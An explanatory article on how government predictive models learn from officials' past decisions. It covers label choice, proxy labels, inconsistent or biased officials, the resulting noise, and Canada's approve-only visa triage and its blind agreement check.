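# Officials' decisions as training data for government algorithms

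## How does an official's decision become training data?

Government agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as who receives a benefit, who may enter the country, which tax returns to audit and whether a report of child neglect calls for a home visit. Many agencies now use predictive models to help with this work, and *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) lists examples from criminal justice, child protection, tax auditing and employment services. Unlike government software that only applies rules people wrote in advance, a predictive model derives its rule from past cases. Much of what an agency knows about those cases is what its officials decided or found at the time. "Official" here means any public employee who decides cases, such as a caseworker, visa officer, fraud investigator or judge.

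### From a claim to a row in a table

In an invented example, Marta applies for a hardship payment, which her city offers to people at risk of losing their homes. She reports a household of three, a monthly income of 1,450 euros and two months of unpaid rent. A caseworker checks the income against payroll records and then phones the landlord, who agrees to drop the eviction if the money arrives by Friday. The caseworker approves the claim, sends a short letter and closes the file. The city's case system keeps the entries from the form and a code for the decision. The phone call, which probably settled the matter, appears only as half a line in a free-text note.

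A few years later the city has thousands of such rows, and a developer wants to build a model that predicts whether a caseworker would approve a claim. Five of the rows look like this (Marta's is claim A):

| Claim | Feature: people in household | Feature: monthly income (euros) | Feature: months of rent owed | Feature: earlier claims | Label: caseworker's decision | Added later: model's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
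| A | 3 | 1,450 | 2 | 0 | Approved | 0.66 |
| B | 1 | 2,300 | 0 | 1 | Refused | 0.12 |
| C | 4 | 1,300 | 3 | 0 | Approved | 0.90 |
| D | 3 | 1,400 | 2 | 0 | Refused | 0.71 |
| E | 1 | 1,900 | 1 | 0 | Approved | 0.38 |

The features are the facts about a case that the model may use. The label is the answer attached to a past case, and the model has to predict it. The last column holds the finished model's output, which was never part of the city's records.

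Supervised learning turns the rows into scores. An algorithm receives many training examples, each a pair of features x and a label y (here 1 for approved, 0 for refused), and searches for a function r(x) whose values lie close to the labels. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives a classic version as its simple example, which minimises the sum of (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all the examples. With unlimited data, the best such function would be a lookup table giving the share of past cases with the label 1 for each combination of features. No agency has enough cases to fill every cell, so the algorithm also has to use cases that are only similar. The result is called a risk score, even when the predicted outcome is a welcome one, and it expresses how likely that outcome is. Marta's 0.66 means that roughly two in three claims like hers ended in approval.

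Suppose the developer kept these five rows out of the training set to test the model. A threshold turns each score into yes or no. At a threshold of 0.5, the model approves A, C and D and refuses B and E, which matches the caseworkers' decisions in three of the five cases. Claim D is a false positive because the prediction is positive and the label is negative. Claim E is a false negative. Raising the threshold to 0.75 corrects D but makes Marta's claim a second false negative. Lowering it to 0.3 corrects E, but D is still a false positive.

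The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. If a score p is accurate, the average harm from approving the claim is (1 − p) times the harm of a wrong approval, and the average harm from refusing it is p times the harm of a wrong refusal. These are equal at p = 0.5 only if both errors are equally bad. A city that regards a wrong refusal as three times as bad as a wrong approval should approve every claim that scores above 0.25. The choice of threshold also depends on capacity. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) considers cut-offs of 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a pretrial risk score. A higher cut-off flags fewer defendants, so their number is more likely to stay below a given capacity.

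The developer measures all of these errors against the label, which is the caseworker's decision. If the caseworker misread the rules when she refused claim D, the developer still counts her refusal as correct and the model's approval as an error.

### Four kinds of label

The developer could have chosen a different column to predict. Government models use at least four kinds of labels, which vary a good deal in how much they reflect officials' judgement.

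A decision such as "visa approved" is entirely an official's judgement, within the limits the law sets. Canada's visa triage system learned from decisions like this. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) used them for research, with a model that predicted which services homelessness caseworkers would assign to each household. Decisions are appealing as training data partly because they are easier to collect than an expert's rules. Expert systems, an earlier generation of software, encoded the explicit reasoning of experts. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, attributes their failure partly to people's inability to always explain how they reason.

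The finding of a check, such as "fraud established", contains a fact, but an official had to look for that fact and decide that it met a definition. Establishing that a claimant received 400 euros too much may take only arithmetic, but deciding whether she meant to deceive anyone takes judgement. *Government Analytics Using Machine Learning*, a World Bank handbook chapter by Bhupatiraju, Chen and colleagues, describes a similar process for payrolls, in which analysts classify paychecks by hand and a model learns from their classifications to predict irregular ones. The model therefore also learns the analysts' idea of what counts as irregular. How much judgement their classifications involve depends on how clear the payroll rules are.

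*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a tool that predicts a later administrative event, a child's placement in foster care. The tool is used in a US county and is similar to an earlier one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Teams of about five social workers decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate, and the tool shows them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will enter foster care within two years. Its developers chose placement because it is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's files, although officials have some discretion over it. The officials who decide on placement are mostly not the ones who see the score, since removal is considered only after an investigator has visited the home. The tool therefore does not simply copy the screening team's habits, but it still predicts what the agency will do, which is not quite the same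 as predicting harm to the child.

An official's decision plays an even smaller part when the label records a later event, such as a released defendant's failure to appear in court. Some judgement remains, for instance over whether someone who turns up three hours late counts as absent. Re-arrest is also a later event, but it is an administrative one that depends on police noticing an offence and choosing to make an arrest. Coleridge Initiative's *Bias and Fairness* points out that if police watch some groups more heavily than others, a label based on arrests can introduce bias into a system meant to predict new crimes.

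An arrest used in place of an offence is a proxy label, a recorded fact that stands in for what the agency cares about. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y* for the outcome that matters to officials and Y for the recorded one. The model has only Y to learn from. Foster care is a proxy for maltreatment, and even "approved" is a proxy for eligibility if the city's aim is to pay everyone who qualifies. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues observe that proxies often capture how an institution responded rather than the condition it was responding to. They describe a health-care algorithm that used expected cost as a proxy for medical need. Black patients generated lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the algorithm underestimated their risk.

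Collecting more rows does not fix a fault like that, because the problem is what the column means, but changing the column the model predicts can. In research on US tax audits cited by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, predicting the amount of misreported income instead of the probability of misreporting made the distribution of audits markedly more equitable, without an explicit fairness constraint. They argue, reasonably, that a choice with such effects is a policy choice that developers should not make alone.

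### Why agencies use records that nobody made for the purpose

The simplest reason to train on officials' decisions is that the records already exist. Bhupatiraju and colleagues note that governments generate administrative data almost daily but seldom use them to improve their own work. The city has already paid its caseworkers to read thousands of files, and a new panel of experts would have to read them all again. A better label can also take years to arrive, whereas a decision is in the database the day an official makes it.

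Past decisions also carry legal authority, since each one is the agency's official answer to a case. Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt's *What's in the Box?* (2021), a study of administrative law that starts from Denmark, describes caseworkers who look for earlier cases of the same kind to guide them in a new one. Their shorter piece, *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), traces this habit to the principle of equality before the law. The caseworker asks whether an application looks more like those colleagues approved or those they denied. A model that learns from the same files makes a cruder version of this comparison.

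But officials made these records to settle cases, not to train a model. A caseworker writes down what she needs to pay the claim or defend a refusal on appeal. Danish law, as Olsen and colleagues summarise it, requires an explanation that covers the main grounds and relates to the specific case, but allows standard wording within those limits. Many refusals may therefore share most of a paragraph. Much of what influenced the official is never recorded in the dataset. Guerdan and colleagues call this unobserved contextual information, and one of their examples is what a social worker learns over the phone when assessing an allegation of maltreatment.

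Claim D in the table matches Marta's claim, A, in every feature, yet the caseworker refused it. Perhaps that landlord would not wait until Friday, or the caseworker made a mistake. The row is the same in both cases, so a learning algorithm can only treat the difference between the decisions on A and D as noise.

Bhupatiraju and colleagues point out that agencies often built their data systems without machine learning in mind, so someone has to join databases that used to run separately and make sure that the same variable has the same name in each.

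### The double role of officials

Few agencies want a model to decide hard cases alone, so they usually keep a human in the loop, meaning that an official takes part in each decision or can change it before it takes effect. The county that Grimon and Mills studied had a fairly strong form of this. Teams could choose whether to consult the tool, did so in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they had access to it, and remained entirely free to decide which families to investigate.

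Suppose Marta's city switches its model on. A new claim arrives, the screen shows 0.71, and the caseworker approves it. She has checked the model's output, but she has also created a new row labelled "approved". When the developer retrains the model next year, that row will be in the training data with Marta's. Unless the city logs how she decided, the row won't show whether she phoned the landlord or simply agreed with the number on the screen. The officials who act as a safeguard on the model's output therefore also produce its future training data through the same decisions.

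Olsen and colleagues use this double role deliberately. They propose that a senior civil servant finalise each machine-written draft and that the final decision go back into the system's training data. The value of this feedback depends on how much the official changes. Olsen and colleagues acknowledge a problem when officials make few or no changes.

Language models that draft decisions depend on the same record, though they use its text more than its columns. Such software can retrieve earlier decisions on similar facts and reuse their wording. The running example in *What's in the Box?* is a Danish rule that compensates parents for lost earnings when they care for a child with a "serious, chronic or long-term illness". The statute does not settle which illnesses count as serious, so in practice much of the answer comes from an office's past decisions. The approach needs a large database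 of decisions that are still good precedent, and its proponents limit it to fields with many similar written cases.

A language model's general knowledge does not seem to replace the record of officials' decisions. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models' rankings of homeless households with the services those households received. The rankings predicted caseworkers' choices only weakly, no better than the official scoring tools did, and for families and young people neither predicted them at all. Newer models might do better, but some of the gap may come from missing information, since a model cannot infer local practice that appears nowhere in its input.

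Language models have also begun to influence which label an analyst picks. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) cite an Anthropic study in which 92 percent of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. In their own experiment, they asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for risk models, using data in which earlier decisions had altered the outcomes. For example, a child whom services have kept safe then looks low-risk on file. Without a hint in the prompt, none of the first six models they tested accounted for this effect in the child-welfare task. Five newer models did so in 23 percent of their responses to that task and 78 percent of their responses to an employment task. When the prompt spelled out the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the rate rose to 99 percent or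 more.

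## What does a model learn when it copies officials?

A model trained on past decisions learns how often officials approved cases with the same recorded features. How useful that rate is depends on how good the decisions are as labels, and they can fall short in three ways. Officials may be inconsistent, so that a claim succeeds with one caseworker and fails with another. They may be biased, so that their errors tend to go in the same direction for a certain kind of applicant. Even a consistent and unbiased decision may not answer the question the agency cares about.

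The social science terms "reliable" and "valid" help distinguish these faults. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) call a measurement reliable if different people get the same result, and valid if it closely reflects what its designer wants to measure. More data can partly correct for the unreliable labels that inconsistent officials produce, but not for labels that are invalid because of bias or a mismatched question.

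### Strict and lenient officials

Suppose that two caseworkers in Marta's city handle many claims that look identical in the database. The strict one approves 60 percent of them and the lenient one 80 percent. If each decides half of the claims, 70 percent of the labels are "approved", so the model gives every such claim a score of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.5, it approves all of them, which neither caseworker did. For every 100 such claims, the city now pays 100 instead of 70. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would refuse all of them. No threshold can reproduce the 70 percent approval rate, because claims with the same score get the same decision.

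Whether this is an improvement depends on why the caseworkers refused some claims. The model has removed an injustice if they were following their moods, but if they had learned something on the phone that isn't in the database, it now approves people they had good reason to refuse. As with claims A and D, the database doesn't show which it was. But if claims are assigned to the two caseworkers at random, both should hear much the same mix of phone calls, so at least the 20-point gap probably comes from the caseworkers themselves.

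How claims are divided between caseworkers also affects what the model learns. In another group of identical claims, the strict caseworker approves 30 percent and the lenient one 60 percent. If they decide equal numbers of claims, the model learns an approval rate of 45 percent and refuses them all. If the lenient caseworker decides three-quarters of them, perhaps because her colleague is on leave, the model learns a rate of 52.5 percent and approves them all.

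Real officials can differ by much more than this. In San Francisco's immigration court, one judge granted asylum in 97.1 percent of cases and another in 4.8 percent, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) by TRAC, a US research project that publishes data on individual judges. The report covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In New York, the range was from 92.4 to 2.6 percent. TRAC's next annual update, *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), cautions that judges also see different cases. Applicants' nationality, whether they have a lawyer and whether they are in detention all vary between judges' caseloads, so the raw range doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the judges.

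US disability insurance offers a cleaner comparison. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) used more than 2.1 million applications that about 8,700 examiners decided in 2005 and 2006. In nearly all cases, software assigned the next application to the next available examiner. Examiners' allowance rates averaged 36 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Some of that spread reflected differences in the applicants. According to ThinkAdvisor's *RAND analyst some SSDI examiners are easy graders* (2012), Maestas told a subcommittee that the standard deviation was about 6 points after adjusting for age, type of health problem and other characteristics. The allowance rates of a moderately lenient examiner (one standard deviation above the average) and a moderately strict one (one below) would therefore differ by about 12 points.

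Maestas and colleagues estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, the final result depended on which examiner first got the file. But this figure compares the most lenient examiner with the strictest. Garcia-Gomez, Koning and colleagues (2023), in *Selective exercise of discretion in disability insurance awards*, point out that Maestas and colleagues also estimated how many awards would change if all examiners had the same allowance rate, and that this estimate was about ten times smaller. Examiners in this program were inconsistent, but most applicants would probably have received the same answer from most of them.

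### Random error and error that depends on the group

To see what inconsistency does to a score, suppose that every claim has a right answer. Let p be the probability that approval is right for a claim with certain features, and let officials err at random at a rate e, whichever answer is right. The record then says "approved" in two situations. Either approval was right and the official saw this, which has probability (1 − e)p, or refusal was right and the official made a mistake, which has probability e(1 − p). The sum is the share of approvals that the model finds in its data:

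(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive a general version in which the error rate can vary with the case and the right answer. At a constant error rate of 10 percent, a claim with p = 0.9 has an observed share of 0.82, and a claim with p = 0.2 has 0.26. The errors move both scores towards 0.5, but the stronger claim still scores higher. The order is preserved for any error rate e below one half, because 1 − 2e is then positive. At one half every claim scores 0.5, and above it the order reverses.

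A threshold of 0.5 also still works when errors are random, since the observed share exceeds 0.5 exactly when the true probability, p, does. Menon and colleagues show that any other threshold t on the true probability corresponds to t + e(1 − 2t) on the observed one, where e is the error rate. A city that wants to approve every claim with p above 0.25, and whose caseworkers err 10 percent of the time, should set the threshold on the model's score at 0.30. If it leaves the threshold at 0.25, it will approve claims with p as low as about 0.19.

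These results assume plenty of data and a model flexible enough to fit it, but the effect also appears in experiments. Menon and colleagues took images of handwritten sixes and sevens, removed the most ambiguous ones, and flipped about 30 percent of the training labels, with more errors on the harder digits. They then trained two kinds of model to tell the digits apart. The models classified 94 to 96 percent of new digits correctly. With 45 percent of the labels flipped, accuracy fell to 69 percent for one model and 81 percent for the other. A model can be considerably more accurate than the labels it learned from.

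This protection can fail when the error rate differs between groups. In the following invented example, caseworkers rarely misjudge group A's claims but often misjudge group B's, perhaps because they find group B's documents harder to read.

| Claim from | Probability that approval is right (p) | Officials' error rate (e) | Share of approvals in the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.68 |
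| Group B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.62 |

The claim from group B is stronger but gets the lower score, so if the city can pay only one of the two, it will pay the weaker one. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about models that rank documents for search queries. A moderate, constant error rate in the labels doesn't change which of two ways of ranking comes out better, but a rate that varies arbitrarily from query to query may.

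The errors in the table are equally common in both directions, but bias often runs in only one. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 40 percent of the group B claims that deserve approval and never wrongly approve one, the same claim with p = 0.80 has an observed share of 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48. This share is below the 0.5 threshold, so the model refuses the claim. Collecting more decisions from caseworkers with the same habit would only make the estimate of 0.48 more exact. Deleting the column for group membership may not help much either if other columns, such as the postcode, carry nearly the same information.

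Fairness rules can also fail when developers check them against faulty labels. One common rule requires a model to approve the same share of deserving applicants in each group. Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) construct an example in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* in which all of group A's labels are correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A model that satisfies the rule on these labels seems to approve 50 percent of deserving applicants in both groups. It actually approves half of the deserving applicants in group A and two-thirds in group B. Without the rule, a separate model for each group would have classified every case correctly.

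Dutch disability insurance decisions show both inconsistency and a systematic pattern, even under detailed rules. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues studied applications from 2006 to 2017. A claimant's degree of disability is the percentage of their former earnings that they can no longer earn, and benefits start at 35 percent. Software searches a database for jobs the claimant could still do. An assessor then reviews the list and can strike out unsuitable jobs, partly because the software can't account for mental capacity and social skills. Striking out a well-paid job raises the degree of disability.

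Among claimants who ended up just above the 35 percent line, assessors had raised the figure in this way for 46.2 percent of those with low former wages and 32.5 percent of those with high wages. Without these changes, a quarter of the low-wage claimants in this group would have received nothing, compared with fewer than 5 percent of the high-wage claimants. The difference remained when Garcia-Gomez and colleagues compared people with similar functional limitations, diagnoses and education.

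This may not be a fault. A low-wage worker needs a more severe impairment to lose the same percentage of earnings, and assessors may find this unfair. They may also see obstacles to work that the software misses. But a model trained on the final awards would learn the link with wages whatever the reason for it, and would apply it to claimants whose mental health it has no information about.

About a quarter of the assessors were more lenient than average with one wage group and stricter than average with the other. Adjusting each assessor's decisions for his or her overall strictness would therefore push some of the training labels in the wrong direction.

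### Decisions that answer a different question

Even if officials were perfectly consistent and fair, an agency would still have to ask what their decisions measure. For example, examiners initially refused about 1.5 million of the US disability applicants in Maestas and colleagues' sample, but 48 percent of those refused eventually received benefits through an appeal or a new application. If a developer used the first decision as the label, 33 percent of cases would be positive, compared with 65 percent if they used the final result.

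The final result is also a flawed label. More than a third of the people examiners refused did not take their case to a judge, so nobody tested those refusals at a hearing. Those who did appeal could present new evidence, and a case that reached a judge took more than two years on average, during which an applicant's health could change. An early refusal that a judge later reversed may therefore have been correct on the evidence at the time. Neither the examiner's decision nor the final result simply records whether someone was able to work when they applied.

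Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when the label differs systematically from the outcome of interest, an additional feature can improve predictions of the label and worsen predictions of the outcome. They call this difference label bias, and their main example is re-arrest as a proxy for a new crime. Their result contradicts developers' usual assumption that additional features can only help, since an algorithm can ignore the useless ones.

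An invented example shows how this happens. Two people each have two past arrests for minor offences. The first lives in a heavily policed area, where one offence in five leads to an arrest, and the second lives where only one in ten does. Their records therefore suggest about 10 past offences for the first person and 20 for the second. Past behaviour is an imperfect guide, so suppose that in the next period each person's offences move halfway towards an average of 15. The first person then commits 12.5 offences, leading to 2.5 arrests, and the second commits 17.5, leading to 1.75 arrests. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score. If the developer adds the neighbourhood, the model correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, but this ranks the first person above the second, who commits more offences.

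Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that a developer should drop such a feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. They prove this for models in which the feature adds a fixed amount to the prediction. The developer can calculate the correlation with the label but usually has to make an assumption about the correlation with the outcome, because nobody has recorded the outcome.

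The researchers then studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests, and a second also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The re-arrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate new offences because no complete record of them exists. They tried a range of assumptions about how the district relates to offending among people of the same age with the same number of arrests. The simpler model predicted offences better when people arrested in heavily policed districts were assumed to be less likely to offend, and the second model did better when they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to. The simulations don't show which assumption is true of the county, so a developer can't determine from the data alone which model to choose.

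Their second case is stronger because the data include a measure of the outcome itself. It uses a synthetic version of the patient records from the health-care algorithm that predicted cost as a proxy for medical need. One model predicted future costs from 150 predictors covering patients' demographics, current health and past costs. A smaller model used only the 128 predictors on current health. The researchers counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every program size they considered, and it also selected more Black patients. The records include a chronic disease only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so this measure may miss need among people with poor access to care, but it is closer to need than cost is.

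The same reasoning applies to officials' decisions. Suppose that Marta's city has two offices, one stricter than the other, and that claimants with the same features are equally likely to be eligible at both. Adding a column for the office helps the model predict decisions, because one office refuses more claims, but it also lowers the scores of eligible people who live near the strict office. If the column shifts every score by the same amount, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' proof implies that the city would predict eligibility better without it. They also find that more information generally helps when labels differ from the truth only by independent random noise. A developer therefore needs some idea of how officials err before choosing the features.

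Finding out what a model has learned usually requires information from outside the officials' decisions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small subset of cases if collecting it for all of them is too expensive. In the city, this could mean a careful second investigation of a few hundred claims. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe how researchers checked the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County by comparing its risk scores with injury records from a children's hospital. Coston and colleagues report that the score for removal from home was also sensitive to children's risk of a later hospital visit for an injury. This is decent evidence that the proxy captures some real harm, although injuries are only one form of maltreatment. They also warn that a second measure may have limitations similar to those of the first.

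### The case for copying officials

Consistency is the easiest advantage to defend. A model gives the same score to the same features every time, so an applicant's result no longer depends on which official handles the file. But the model can't use what officials know and the database doesn't record. Garcia-Gomez and colleagues make this point about disability insurance, where tighter rules would reduce luck but also prevent assessors from using what they learn about a claimant's skills and condition. Consistency also spreads bias, because a model with the same bias as one caseworker affects everyone who applies, not just the people on that caseworker's caseload.

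A model can also average out individual officials' errors, within limits. Random mistakes largely cancel out if they are not too frequent, do not vary in the wrong way between kinds of cases, and come from enough officials. The last condition can fail even in a huge dataset. Some US disability offices sent urgent cases to examiners who specialised in them, and if one such specialist decides nearly all claims of a rare type, the model learns that person's habits rather than an average. Errors that officials share do not cancel out. Researchers have used agreement among officials to fill in missing labels, but officials who had the same training may well make the same mistake. A high agreement rate, such as that of Canada's visa triage, means that the algorithm and an official reach the same decision in a large share of cases. It can't reveal a bias that the algorithm learned from officials,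 because both would share that bias.

Some agencies may reply that they want a model to reproduce their settled practice, whatever its faults. An official's decision is then both the label and the goal. This aim is reasonable for routine work in a stable field where superiors and courts have reviewed the practice, and it fits the principle that like cases should be treated alike. But it requires a settled practice. If some officials are strict and others lenient, a model trained on all their decisions may learn an average that no official ever followed.

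US asylum decisions don't reflect one consistent practice that a model could learn. In June 2026, judges granted asylum in 5.5 percent of cases, down from more than 50 percent at one point in the Biden administration, according to TRAC. Only 43 percent of the judges who decided asylum cases in the 2026 fiscal year had been serving before President Trump took office in 2025. Many longer-serving judges also became stricter. Of the 130 who decided cases throughout the period from 2021 to 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share at the end than at the beginning, and their refusal rates rose by 33 percentage points on average. A model trained on all six years would learn a mixture of these practices, weighted by how many cases the judges decided in each year.

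## What does Canada's visa triage show about learning from officers' approvals?

Since 2018, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used a model trained on visa officers' decisions to assess applications for temporary resident visas, usually called visitor visas. The model can approve an applicant's eligibility by itself, but it can't refuse anything. Eligibility covers the conditions for the visa, including whether the officer is satisfied that the visitor will leave on time. The model doesn't deal with the other assessment, admissibility, which covers security, criminal record, health and similar grounds for keeping someone out.

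The first pilot dates to 2017 and covered online applications from China, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a summary of internal papers by the immigration law firm Meurrens Law. In 2018, the system went into regular use for those applications and started on applications from India. In January 2022, IRCC (2022) announced that the system had helped process more than 1 million applications and would now cover all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The department updated the China and India models that month and added a third for every other country, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister. All three models work the same way.

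### How a file reaches a tier

The triage system first applies rules written by experienced visa officers. The department's Beijing office wrote the rules for China. The rules pick out files that need extra documents, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone, and files with a warning sign, such as a past criminal conviction. These files go straight to an officer without being sorted by the model.

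The department then sorts the remaining files using rules that machine learning found in past files. The model is a decision tree, which divides files by a series of either-or questions. In an invented example, the first question is whether the applicant has visited Canada in the past ten years, and the second is whether she has a job at home. Each path through the questions ends in a group of similar past files, called a leaf. If officers approved 995 of the 1,000 past files in a leaf, they would very probably approve a new file that lands there too. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* explains that the department keeps its rules secret to prevent fraud, so outsiders can't tell how high this share must be for automatic approval.

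Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, describes three tiers:

| Route | Who decides eligibility? | Who checks admissibility and makes the final decision? | Does the daily blind check include it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex under the officers' rules | Officer | Officer | No |
| Tier 1, simplest files | Model | Officer | Yes, 10 percent of files |
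| Tier 2, medium complexity | Officer | Officer | No |
| Tier 3, high complexity | Officer | Officer | No |

Officers can overturn the model's decision on a Tier 1 file, but they are instructed not to revisit eligibility unless they find contrary information while checking admissibility or the passport. The Director General who approved the officers' rules is the official decision-maker for all of the model's approvals.

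### Did the model learn from refusals too?

Nalbandian reports that the training data came from applications approved between 2015 and 2017, although she also dates the data to 2015–2016. Approvals alone could not have been enough, because every leaf of the decision tree would have had an approval rate of 100 percent and the tree could not have separated easy files from hard ones.

In Canada's visa triage, the training label is the officer's decision, whether approval or refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined a technical review that Canada's National Research Council wrote in 2018, along with the department's algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system's risks with which the review was later published. The paper reports that the review discusses the problem of refusals being a relatively small class in the data, so the model must have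 learned from refusals as well as approvals. Meurrens Law also describes an algorithm that searches for combinations of characteristics that reliably lead to approval or refusal.

The review also discusses under-sampling, which means leaving out some of the common class so that an algorithm doesn't largely ignore the rare one. This changes what a leaf's approval rate means. Suppose officers approved 97 of every 100 past files, and the developer keeps 3 of those 97 approvals, chosen at random, along with all 3 refusals. A leaf that had 99 approvals for each refusal now has about three (99 × 3/97), so its approval rate appears to be 75 percent instead of 99. The developer has to convert such rates back before comparing them with a threshold for automatic approval.

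The National Research Council endorsed retraining the model every three months, but Nalbandian could not establish how often the department did so. Bellissimo (2022) adds in *Differential Outcomes in IRCC Decisions*, a lawyer's brief to a parliamentary committee, that retraining also uses data on "non-compliant" visitors. If so, some of the later training data reflect what happened after officers granted visas, and not only the officers' judgement beforehand. The public has no access to these data.

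### The daily blind check

Each day, the department sent 10 percent of Tier 1 files to officers for a full assessment without telling them that the model had already found the applicants eligible. It then compared the officers' decisions with the model's, aiming for 99 percent agreement. Nalbandian reports that the system met this target from its launch until 19 February 2020.

Hiding the model's answer protects the comparison from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output when one's own judgement would differ. Officers rarely reconsider eligibility in the other 90 percent of Tier 1 files, so those files no longer produce independent decisions by officers that could serve as new labels. The sample is therefore also a source of fresh training data.

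It is unclear whether the check still runs in this form. After hearings in 2022, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration described the daily 10 percent review as ongoing, but its source was an IRCC overview from 2020 or earlier. In 2023, CIC News' *Minister Fraser clarifies how IRCC uses AI in application processing* reported "regular monitoring and quality assurance" without describing the method. In its current explanation of its tools, the department promises routine reviews of whether their results match those of a full human review, but it gives no sampling rate or results. The 2026 briefing doesn't mention a blind check.

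The 99 percent figure is therefore more than six years old. It predates the 2022 update of the China and India models, and it can't apply to the model for all other countries, which didn't exist yet.

### What does 99 percent agreement mean?

Sampling error is the easiest limitation to deal with. If officers disagree with the model in 6 of 600 checks, the observed disagreement rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.2 percent, so the true rate could easily miss the target. With 600 disagreements in 60,000 checks, the interval narrows to about 0.9 to 1.1 percent. A system that handles hundreds of thousands of files can collect enough checks to make this uncertainty small.

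More checks don't help with the other limitations. The sample contains only files that the model approved, so the agreement rate is the share of these files that officers also approve. To judge that rate, one has to know what share of all the files sorted by the model officers would approve. If they would approve 97 percent, a Tier 1 rate of 99 percent is only 2 percentage points better than approving everything, which requires no machine learning. If they would approve only 80 percent, the same Tier 1 rate is a much better result.

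Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects agreement for chance, shows why Tier 1 files alone are not enough. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two deciders would reach if each kept their own approval rate but decided without regard to the file. In the blind check, the model approves 100 percent of files and officers approve 99 percent, so the expected agreement is 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.01 = 0.99. The observed agreement is also 0.99, which makes κ zero. It would be zero at an agreement rate of 90 percent too. This doesn't mean that the model is useless, only that nobody can measure how well it separates files from a sample in which it always gives the same answer.

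The agreement rate also leaves out files that the model wrongly kept out of Tier 1. A developer could raise the rate by reserving Tier 1 for the safest files, but this would send many more simple files to officers. Officers may well approve them. Visitor records, which let people extend a visit, go through a similar tool, and IRCC notes that officers still approve most of the applications that the tool doesn't. But the agreement rate doesn't reflect the applicants' longer wait or the officers' lost time.

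Some disagreements may have little to do with the model, because officials often differ among themselves, as the disability and asylum figures show. If two officers independently assessed the same Tier 1 files and agreed on 98 percent, the model's 99 percent agreement with officers would be as good as anyone could expect. If they agreed on 99.9 percent, most of the model's disagreements would need another explanation. Finding out which is the case would require a second officer to assess the same files.

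The most serious limitation is that the blind check cannot reveal bias that officers and the model share. In an invented example, applicants from two regions are equally likely to deserve a visa, but officers have approved 99.5 percent of those from region A and 93 percent of those from region B. If automatic approval requires a past approval rate of 99 percent, only region A's files enter Tier 1. All the files in the blind check then come from region A, and officers agree with the model on about 99.5 percent of them. Their harsher treatment of region B does not affect this number. Region B's applicants all go to officers for full review, possibly the same officers whose decisions created the gap.

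An earlier decision can also affect an applicant twice. The department's example of a routine file is an application from someone it approved to visit Canada within the past ten years. If an officer wrongly refuses someone, the refusal becomes a wrong label in the training data, and the person may lack the travel history that leads to Tier 1 when they apply again.

A decision that matches an officer's can still be wrong. Checking whether visitors kept to their visa conditions would be a more direct test, but this is known only for people who were admitted. Nalbandian reports that the department tracks such behaviour and may change the model in response, but it is unclear how it does this.

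### The case for automating only approvals

Approve-only automation lets a system approve a case on its own but sends any case that might be refused to an official. The department uses it mainly so that officers can spend less time on files they would very probably approve and more on those that need more judgement. It also wants a trained officer to remain accountable for every refusal. The department's impact assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its effect on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the model makes only positive decisions.

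This design suits the way the model works. A refusal needs reasons that a court can examine, and "officers refused most people like you" would be a poor one. A wrong approval of eligibility doesn't directly harm the applicant, though it harms the immigration system if the visitor doesn't leave. An officer still sees the file before the visa is issued.

Das and colleagues report that the National Research Council suggested trying more complex methods, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. A member of the team told Nalbandian that the less transparent alternative performed only slightly better.

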